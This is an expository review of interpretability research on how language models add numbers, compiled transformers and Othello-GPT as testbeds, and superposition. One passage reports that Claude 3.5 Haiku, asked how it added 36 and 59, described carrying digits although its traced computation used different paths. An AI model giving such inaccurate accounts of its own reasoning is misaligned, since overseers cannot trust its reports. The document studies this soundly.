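Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this division of labour in GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, phrased in ordinary English, until it got 99.7 percent of new sums right. They then converted the residual stream into a prediction after every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the prediction was rarely exact but often within 10 of the right answer.

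The contributions of individual layers to the logits had a wave pattern too. For 15 + 93, one MLP layer favoured all even numbers, and others favoured numbers around 108. Zhou and colleagues counted waves with periods up to about 10 as short and the others as long. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The researchers tested what the waves did by filtering them out of the layers' outputs.

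| Waves removed | From attention | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The percentages are the accuracy that remained. The mistakes were also of the expected kinds. Without the long waves in the MLP layers, the model was often off by 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct. Without the short waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. The MLP layers therefore mainly supply the approximate size of the answer, and the attention layers contribute more to the last digit.

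The toy network learned its waves from the sums themselves, but GPT-2 got them from its earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random weights, it showed no such waves, reached only 94.4 percent accuracy and was often off by one. The smallest GPT-2 reached 54 percent from random weights, but 100 percent in all five runs when they gave it the pretrained model's number vectors and kept those fixed. GPT-2's periods also suggest a different origin, because 2, 5 and 10 fit the decimal system, while the toy network's frequencies had no such meaning.

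Zhou and colleagues found similar short waves in the layers of GPT-J (6 billion weights) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), which had no further training on sums and were given only four worked examples in the prompt. This suggests that the waves are not just a product of such training. They could not inspect GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but those models' errors were all multiples of 10. A separate, more reliable mechanism for the last digit would produce this pattern, but other methods could too.

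### A helix for numbers

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made the strongest case that language models use the clock itself. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, without further training, on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent right, respectively.

They proposed that the vector for a number a combines a straight line with four circles:

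h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), … ], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

They fitted the matrix C to the model's activations. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and they also call the version with four circles a helix. The four-circle version has nine components, compared with 4,096 in GPT-J's residual stream.

To test whether the model uses this shape, they ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in activations for the right one. Patching in the real activations raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34 at the most effective layer. Patching in only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 percent as much. The circles without the line gave 6.83, and a nine-term polynomial gave 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so the number of adjustable coefficients alone does not explain the result.

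In GPT-J, they found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits for the answer. Patching 20 of the 448 heads gave 84 percent of the effect of patching them all, and patching 11 of the 28 MLP layers gave 95 percent of the effect of patching all 28. With 1 percent of its neurons intact and the others fixed at their average values, the model completed 80 percent of the prompts. Replacing the inputs of those neurons with formulas based on the helix preserved about three quarters of that performance.

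This is good evidence for the start and end of the clock algorithm, but not for the middle. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers use the same trigonometric identities as the toy network, but they could not isolate that computation and note that Nanda and colleagues could not either. They also cite work by Yip and colleagues on the pizza algorithm, in which the MLP layer doubles the angle by a form of numerical integration. GPT-J could be using something like that, or another method that ends in the same helix, so "clock" seems too specific a name for what Kantamneni and Tegmark found.

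The helix also does not capture everything in a number's vector. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, it did worse than nine components chosen by principal component analysis. The helix for a + b had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, perhaps because Llama's MLP layers have a different design. Models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, must need extra steps to combine the digits.

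### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and concluded that these models had no single algorithm for arithmetic. They also studied Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and covered subtraction, multiplication and division as well as addition.

They used activation patching to find the parts of Llama3-8B that mattered, then replaced the activations of all the other parts with averages. The parts left intact accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the correct answer. In the middle and late MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5 percent, were enough for each operation.

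Most of these neurons seemed to follow simple rules. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when one of the numbers was in a certain range. On a problem such as 226 − 68, many of these neurons each raise the logit of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

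They then switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. In a second experiment, they chose which neurons to switch off for each problem, using the rules that should apply to it. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of important neurons chosen at random. The rules therefore help predict which neurons a given sum depends on.

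The matching was more lenient. A neuron counted as following a rule if the overlap between the problems that activated it and those the rule covered exceeded 0.6. The researchers defined the categories of rules after looking at the neurons, and they admit that these categories reflect what people find easy to recognise.

In Pythia-6.9B, the rules accumulated gradually between steps 23,000 and 143,000 of training. Nikankin and colleagues found no earlier mechanism that the rules replaced. This looks unlike grokking, in which a general algorithm takes over from a memorised list. However, they examined the model only about every 10,000 steps, starting when it could already do arithmetic, so they could have missed a quick change at the beginning.

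The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. If a neuron's input is a wave in a + b with a period of 10, and the neuron cuts off the low part of the wave, it responds only to sums with certain last digits. A researcher could record that response as a rule about the result modulo 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe waves because they start from the representation, while Nikankin and colleagues start from the neurons' responses and describe rules. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features are involved but consider them only part of the mechanism. They are probably right, because a rule such as "between 150 and 180" does not follow naturally from waves with short periods.

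### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, and found two parallel paths for 36 + 59.

One path approximates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activates another for a sum near 92. The second path computes the last digit. When one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, it activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

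The step that joins 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. A network needs some intermediate step of this kind because a single neuron that adds one contribution from each number cannot detect all the pairs that make 5 and nothing else. Suppose the neuron's input is f(a) + g(b), and it is active when this total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, then f(1) + g(4) + f(2) + g(3) is positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same sum, so the neuron must also be active for at least one of those pairs, though neither makes 5.

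The same feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where a measurement began at minute 6 and measurements typically lasted 38 or 39 minutes. Another was citations of the journal *Polymer*, where volume 36 implies the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature in these citations with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This intervention is convincing because the new last digit matches the sum 9 + 9 = 18. It also suggests that the model has a reusable component for adding digits, not just memorised sums.

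When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for the original answer contained the approximate path and the last-digit path instead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. Asking a model how it got an answer is therefore not a reliable way to find out which algorithm it used.

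Lindsey and colleagues do not quantify how much of Haiku's addition the two paths explain. They say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even on those prompts it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The graphs also describe a more readable replacement model, which reproduces the original imperfectly. The account is clear but has less quantitative support than the one for GPT-J.

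### How much of the toy algorithm recurs

The parts of the clock algorithm have transferred to different degrees:

| Part of the algorithm | Toy network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers as points on circles | Yes, at five frequencies | Yes in GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia and Llama, with periods that suit decimal numbers |
| Trigonometric identities that add the angles | Mostly; the products are in the MLP output | A helix for a + b appears, but by an unknown route |
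| Several partial answers that agree only on the right one | Yes | Yes, including in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Nothing else needed | Nearly; removing the rest lowered the loss | No; models also use approximate size, number ranges and memorised digit sums |

The first of these parts is the clearest case of transfer, because interventions as well as correlations support it. But the resemblance may come as much from the decimal system as from anything networks have in common. Using several partial answers is a more general idea, and an engineer might well have thought of it without a toy network.

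None of the four studies found the complete algorithm in a language model. The difference between the toy network and a language model is clearest when researchers replace neurons with formulas. In the toy network, replacing 433 of the 512 neurons left accuracy unchanged. In GPT-J, replacing the most important 1 percent of neurons lost about a quarter of the performance those neurons could provide, measured on sums the model normally gets right.

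The toy network still helped researchers who studied larger models. Kantamneni and Tegmark took their hypothesis from Nanda and colleagues, and without it they would have had less reason to fit circles to GPT-J's activations or look for a helix representing a + b.

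## Testbeds with known answers: compiled transformers and Othello

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a helix in GPT-J, Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in it, and researchers had no known answer to show which description was closer to the truth. Toy networks can help because, when researchers already know what a network computes, they can check whether an interpretability method gives the right answer. The aim is to calibrate the method, whether or not language models contain the same mechanism.

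### The case for known answers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares interpretability research to developing a microscope without a specimen of known shape. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) says the field needs test cases with known answers because researchers have often treated hypotheses as conclusions. One of its examples is the dispute over how small networks learn group operations.

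Physicists study the harmonic oscillator (an idealised spring) and the hydrogen atom because they can solve them exactly and use the solutions to think about messier systems. Simon and colleagues compare these systems to simplified neural networks whose training equations people can solve. For example, in networks without the function that replaces negative sums with zero, the equations predict that training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks also often learn simpler functions first. Simon and colleagues add that any complete theory of training would have to cover the solvable cases too. They are not discussing tests of interpretability methods, but by the same reasoning, a method for recovering algorithms from networks ought to recover one that a researcher put there.

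### Compiling a program into weights

Olah had compared a network's weights to a compiled program without source code. Tracr, a tool from Google DeepMind, is an actual compiler for transformers. A researcher writes a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer, and Tracr converts it into weights. Some RASP operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Others select which positions to read from and average the values there, as an attention head does.

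One short program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input x, a, c, x it runs as follows:

| RASP instruction | Result | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | MLP layer |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | Each position selects itself and all earlier ones | Where an attention head reads |
| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | What the same head writes |

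The compiled network's residual stream has 14 numbers per position. Twelve encode the input, including the token, its position and a constant 1. The other two start at zero and hold the program's variables. The MLP layer writes is_x into one, and the attention head writes the running average into the other. For example, at the third position the head averages 1, 0 and 0. Attention can never be exactly zero, so Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 to give unselected positions a negligible share. The network also has two layers that do nothing, because Tracr's transformers must start with attention and alternate it with MLP layers.

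The main objection to this network is that a person can read it at a glance. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that no features overlap. A method could do well on such networks just by finding the few nonzero parts. Lindner and colleagues accordingly call success on compiled networks "a minimum bar". They also mention the opposite risk, that a good method might fail on compiled networks because it depends on some property found only in trained ones.

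They tried to make the networks more realistic by training a compression of the residual stream while keeping the compiled weights fixed. The program above still worked with 6 numbers per position instead of 14, and the compression dropped the tokens a, b and c, which the program does not need. A compressed sorting program was also almost always right, but its layers' outputs no longer closely matched the original's. The original used a separate number for each place a token could move to, whereas the compressed version seemed to store the place as a single number. Even this limited training changed the computation, so the source code no longer described exactly what the network did.

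### Planting a circuit by training

Gupta and colleagues addressed this by training new transformers to compute their answers in the same way as a given program. They first assign each step of the program to an attention head or MLP layer. During training, they run the program and the network on one input, but in both they replace a step's value with its value on another input. Suppose the input is x, a, c, x, and the value of is_x comes from a, a, a, a. The program then outputs 0 at every position. The network must also output 0, even though its input contains two x's, so the part assigned to is_x has to carry that value.

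An earlier version of this training left the unassigned parts of the network alone, and those parts influenced the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap activations in those parts and penalise the network if its output changes. They built 86 networks this way, 85 of them from Tracr programs, and the weights they compared were distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks. When they set unassigned parts to zero instead of swapping their activations, the output did change. They say the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, but also note that many researchers consider setting parts to zero unreliable.

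They used 16 of the networks to compare five automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which parts it can mask out. If one score were picked at random from each method, ACDC's would be higher about 74 percent of the time. The two had seemed about equally good when researchers judged them mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, which may be incomplete.

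A third method, edge attribution patching, estimates the importance of connections from gradients. It did badly, but the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them until they made no mistakes. A refined version that could handle the small gradients did about as well as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the circuits in such small networks will not find faithful ones in leading language models. That seems too strong, since a method could fail on these networks because of how they were trained.

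### A network that learned Othello

In the Othello testbed, the known answer is the board position after each move, which anyone can work out from the rules, rather than an algorithm built into the network. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so the list of moves does not directly give the position.

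In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. It had one token for each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc, and was given no information about the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that excluded every game starting with one of the four possible opening moves. It made illegal predictions 0.02 percent of the time, so the network had not simply memorised games.

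Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7 percent of the time. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong about 25 percent of the time on an untrained network, so the low error was not just a product of the probe. They concluded that the network represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

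Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, not whether it is black or white, which the probes had been trained to detect.

| Type of probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| With a hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
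| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The difference arises because colour depends on whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A disc's colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add multiples of m and t, which cannot give their product, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute it. Averaged over a whole game, about half the squares are empty, so a linear probe that found the empty squares and guessed the colours would be right about 75 percent of the time, which matches the table. The first researchers had a perfect record of the board but misjudged the representation because they labelled discs by colour, as a person would.

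### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether the network uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed as errors. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially convincing because the network could not have seen such boards in training.

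Nanda and colleagues replaced this repeated adjustment with a single addition at each layer. To turn an opponent's disc into the current player's, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream, which gave 0.10 errors. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which gave 0.02 errors.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that even a one-layer network encodes the board linearly, but that only deeper networks use this encoding to make predictions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral and LLaMA-2, and concluded that all of them had learned the board layout.

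### Many local rules

An eight-layer transformer cannot update the board after every move, as a person would, because a game can require up to 60 updates one after another. It has to reconstruct the position in some other way, and neurons with narrow rules seem to do much of this reconstruction. One neuron in the second layer pushes the model's representation of squares B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if the last move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule does not apply to similar lines elsewhere on the board, and later layers correct the result when it is wrong, as it sometimes is.

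*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) used decision trees to search for such rules automatically. Many neurons followed compact rules, and intervening on those neurons changed the network's predictions as expected. The rules did not capture the network's more distributed computation.

The network does not always need the full board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues sometimes found the correct set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler cues are enough when few squares are empty, since each empty square is then more likely to be a legal move. However, editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, with an average of only 0.11 errors. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) therefore treats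 Othello-GPT as a case in which a world model (an internal model of whatever produces the data) explains only part of the behaviour and brittle heuristics explain some of the rest.

### Does the network have a coherent board?

A high rate of legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes legal moves in more than 99 percent of positions because columns are rarely full.

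Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. Two openings that reach the same board should allow the same later moves, and two that reach different boards should allow different moves at some point. The Othello network trained on random games did well on both tests. A version that Li and colleagues had trained on championship games did badly. For most pairs of openings that led to the same board, it treated the two openings differently. It also failed immediately when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves with other legal ones.

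Vafa and colleagues say that the older tests had not distinguished the two networks. That is slightly unfair, because Li and colleagues had already reported that the championship version made illegal predictions 5 percent of the time and that its board was harder to read. Vafa and colleagues also conclude that networks recover more structure from random games than from real ones. But the championship version had trained on fewer than 1 percent as many games, which could explain much of the difference.

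They found a clearer mismatch in networks trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks almost always predicted a legal turn, and a linear probe could read the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time. But on the test of whether they allowed the same continuations after different routes to the same state, the networks scored between 0.05 and 0.50 (a true map would score 1). One network gave valid directions for 99 percent of trips, but only 69 percent when each turn had a 1 percent chance of being replaced by a random legal one. An accurate probe evidently did not guarantee that the network had a usable map. The exact scores depend on how much probability a turn needs to count as allowed, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that avoids this choice.

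### Scoring sparse autoencoders on board games

Board games also make it possible to check the dictionaries that sparse autoencoders learn. There is no list of the features a good autoencoder should find in ordinary language. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used language models trained on chess and Othello games, where they could list properties such as "there is a knight on F3". They scored autoencoders by how well the dictionary items captured these properties, and used the scores to guide their work on a new training technique. The technique did better both on this measure and on older ones that don't need such a list.

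This test is stricter than asking whether a person or a language model can describe an item, but people still have to write the list. If the list had contained only black and white discs, an autoencoder that correctly found Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" could have scored badly.

### When several answers fit

Marking a method right or wrong assumes there is one right answer. Méloux and colleagues (2025), whom Sun and Toneva cite, cast doubt on this assumption. They found that many incompatible circuits can fit the same tiny network, and that a circuit can fit more than one algorithm.

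A made-up network with four neurons illustrates the problem. Its inputs a and b are each 0 or 1, and it has to detect when exactly one of them is 1:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

h₃ = max(0, a + b)

h₄ = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄)

The answer is yes if the output is above ¼. With h₃ and h₄ ablated, h₁ and h₂ still give ½ when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. With h₁ and h₂ ablated instead, h₃ and h₄ give the same results by counting the ones and cancelling the total when there are two. Each pair passes the ablation test by itself, but the pairs share no neurons and use different algorithms.

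Gupta and colleagues largely avoided this ambiguity by penalising every route to the answer except the planted one. Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so a method that finds every planted circuit in their networks might still, in a language model, return only one of several circuits that fit equally well, with no sign that the others exist.

Sun and Toneva's test for whether two networks share an algorithm is meant to avoid this problem. They make variants of each network by altering parts that its circuit does not use, then check whether the network's internal representations are closer to its own variant's than to the other network's. The score is near 1 if its own variant is closer only about half the time, and 0 if it is always closer.

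They calibrated this measure on six transformers, hand-coded in RASP, that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. Sun and Toneva trained 100 variants of each using the technique of Gupta and colleagues. Scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group but only 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the measure detected the main difference in method.

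They then applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia models on a task where the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier work that had found different circuits in the two families, but here researchers had inferred the reference circuits from the models rather than planting them.

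## Superposition: a toy model and the neurons it was meant to explain

In the Othello work, researchers knew from the rules of the game what the network ought to represent. They have no such guide for InceptionV1, where one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore made up the features themselves and trained tiny networks to store them in fewer dimensions than there were features. They were testing superposition, Olah's guess that networks represent more features than they have neurons.

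A lot of later research relied on that guess. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) blamed superposition for making larger structures much harder to find in language models than in vision models. Researchers also developed sparse autoencoders, their main tool in the following years, to undo superposition.

### Too many features for the space

The input to the toy network is a list x of n numbers, each standing for one feature, such as a floppy ear in a picture. Each number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and tries to rebuild it:

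h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU is the usual function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Column i of the matrix W, written W_i, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The same matrix turned on its side, Wᵀ, reads the features back out, and b shifts each output up or down. Training minimises

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance that the researchers assigned to feature i.

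Storing an extra feature lets the network rebuild more of the list. But once there are more than m features, their directions can't all be at right angles, so each active feature makes some of the others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. If the network has no ReLU, interference always adds more error than storing extra features removes, so the network stores the m most important features and drops the rest.

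With the ReLU, the network did the same as long as most features were active most of the time. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than m of them, starting with the less important ones. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative b can also remove small positive interference. Sparsity helps because rarely active features seldom interfere with each other.

### Two features, one number

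The smallest case has two features and a single number to store them in. The network can store just the first feature, with W = (1, 0), just the second, with W = (0, 1), or both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). In the third case, h = x₁ − x₂, and with b = 0 the two outputs are max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁).

| Input | h | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
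| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The network recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but not the two together. If each feature is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the other, both are active in only 0.25 percent of cases (0.05 × 0.05).

Let p be the probability that each feature is active, and let both features be equally important. Sharing gives a lower loss than keeping only one feature when p is below 4/7, or about 57 percent. When both features are active, sharing makes each output wrong by the smaller of the two inputs, whose square averages 1/6, so the average loss is p²/3. A network that keeps only the first feature does best on the second by always outputting its average value, p/2, which gives a loss of p/3 − p²/4. At p = 0.05, the losses are 0.0008 for sharing and 0.016 for keeping one feature, so sharing is about 19 times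 better. At p = 1, when both features are always active, sharing is four times worse.

This threshold depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, sharing is better than dropping it only when p is below 16 percent.

Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of each of the three arrangements over a range of sparsities and importances, and trained ten networks at each setting. The loss of each arrangement changes smoothly, but where two loss curves cross, the best arrangement changes abruptly. The trained networks also changed abruptly from one arrangement to another, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice.

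### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features, the networks arranged them in regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on 400 equally important features with 30 dimensions to store them in, and measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum counts how many features share its direction, including feature i itself. Two features in opposite directions each get 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension. Five features in a plane form a regular pentagon, with angles of 72 and 144 degrees between them. The sum is 1 + 2cos²72° + 2cos²144° = 2.5, so each feature gets 2/5 of a dimension.

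The measured values clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra of four features, 2/3 for triangles and 1/2 for opposite pairs, which were the most stable arrangement. Similar shapes appear in the physics problem of placing electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible.

In the pentagon, a feature with the value 1 adds about 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours and subtracts about 0.81 from those of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and b reduces the positive ones. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer, the others moved towards it. When it became rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing the rare feature. They suspected that this geometry was at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

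Real features are not independent, so the researchers also tested features that tend to occur together. The network stored these at right angles when it had room and side by side when it had less. In the tightest cases, it merged them into a single average. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

### What the toy network leaves open

The toy network described so far has no neurons in the usual sense, because one can rotate h in any way and adjust W to match without changing the output. Elhage and colleagues created neurons by applying a ReLU to h as well. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron represented one feature when features were often active, and several when they were rarely active. At some sparsities, one network contained both kinds of neuron, much as InceptionV1 does.

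This version worked less well as a model. The researchers trained 1,000 copies for each setting and showed the one with the lowest loss. The networks also bypassed the extra ReLU where possible, because it didn't help rebuild the input. Another version was trained to output the absolute value of each input, which required the ReLU. It could do this while storing features in superposition, which suggests that networks can use superposition for computation as well as storage.

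The toy networks show that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but not that it explains the polysemantic neurons in real networks. Elhage and colleagues gave the toy networks a fixed list of sparse features and a loss that rewards recovering every one, and both conditions favour superposition. An image classifier only has to produce the right label, and its features may not form a list at all. Elhage and colleagues themselves said it was "very unclear" how much carried over to real networks.

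Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two neurons store two features as (1, 1) and (1, −1), each neuron helps represent both features, even though there is one dimension per feature and the features don't interfere.

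### Evidence from real networks

Language models almost certainly have more features than their residual streams have dimensions. GPT-2-XL has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a residual stream 1,600 numbers wide, so its token vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the toy model to connect this shortage of dimensions to scaling laws. When a network stores many more features than it has dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two features is inversely proportional to the network's width, so doubling the width halves the loss from interference. This holds for a wide range of assumptions about how common each feature is. They found that open language models did store many more features than they had dimensions, and that their losses fell roughly as predicted.

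This is a plausible explanation of why larger models do better, and it doesn't depend on knowing what the features are. But it concerns the residual stream, which has no natural axes. A network could have a very crowded residual stream and still have MLP neurons that each respond to a single feature.

Superposition also requires a network to represent a combination of things roughly as the sum of their vectors. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) checks this in a vision transformer. The network's activations for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball added up to approximately its activations for a picture of both, and photographs of a dog and a cat gave a similar result. This doesn't establish superposition, because a network with one neuron per feature would also be additive.

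In 2023, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues gathered more direct evidence about neurons by training probes to detect features in language models from the activations of only k neurons. With k = 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best indicates a feature. If a probe using several neurons does much better, the model has probably spread the feature over them. They found good evidence for superposition in early layers, where features were spread over combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated things. The evidence was weaker in middle layers, where some features of the wider context seemed to have a neuron to themselves.

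Attempts to label neurons automatically were less encouraging. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a project in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, or 1.7 percent, accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation. In January 2026, Liu, Miao and colleagues still described polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models in *NeuronScope*, and proposed a system of several AI agents to explain them.

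Gorton found that sparse autoencoders can split some polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 into cleaner parts. This is expected under superposition, but a neuron that responds to several related things can also be split. None of these results shows why the things share a neuron, and an observer who overlooked what related things had in common would report them as an unrelated mixture.

### The cat-and-car neuron again

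In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the people who had made the original observation, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread the InceptionV1 evidence and that superposition was the wrong explanation for it. Cammarata had spent months on InceptionV1's curve detectors and had since moved to Goodfire, a company that does interpretability research.

He now thinks that neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. According to Leiphone's account of the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the pointed face of a fox, a flame, the V-shaped spray from a fireboat and the tapering front of a car all activate it. Round things, such as balls and wheels, suppress it most strongly.

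Cammarata blames feature visualisation for the original misreading. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so the method tends to add animal parts that have little to do with the neuron's main function. He changed the settings so that the visualisations activated the network more as real photographs do, and also looked at what suppressed each neuron.

This reading is easy to test. Anyone can draw a V, as Cammarata and colleagues drew curves, and vary its angle and colour. A convincing result would also have to account for the cat legs that the researchers reported in 2020.

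The other famous example was a car detector. The network seemed to spread its output across dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata says no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. Leiphone reports that he traced the circuit with gradients and ablations and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical things facing the camera. These include cars seen from the front, whose signal goes on to neurons that classify cars.

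If he is right, the published case for superposition in InceptionV1 loses its main example. Cammarata writes that it was the only such circuit the team showed or he ever saw, and he knows of no second published case. The lack of a second case after six years is notable, although researchers working on language models had mostly switched from looking for such circuits between neurons to using sparse autoencoders.

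### Better architecture, clearer neurons

The last layer of InceptionV1 was the hardest to interpret, and the team could explain almost none of its neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. He could then easily interpret 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer. He trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes, and all were broadly readable.

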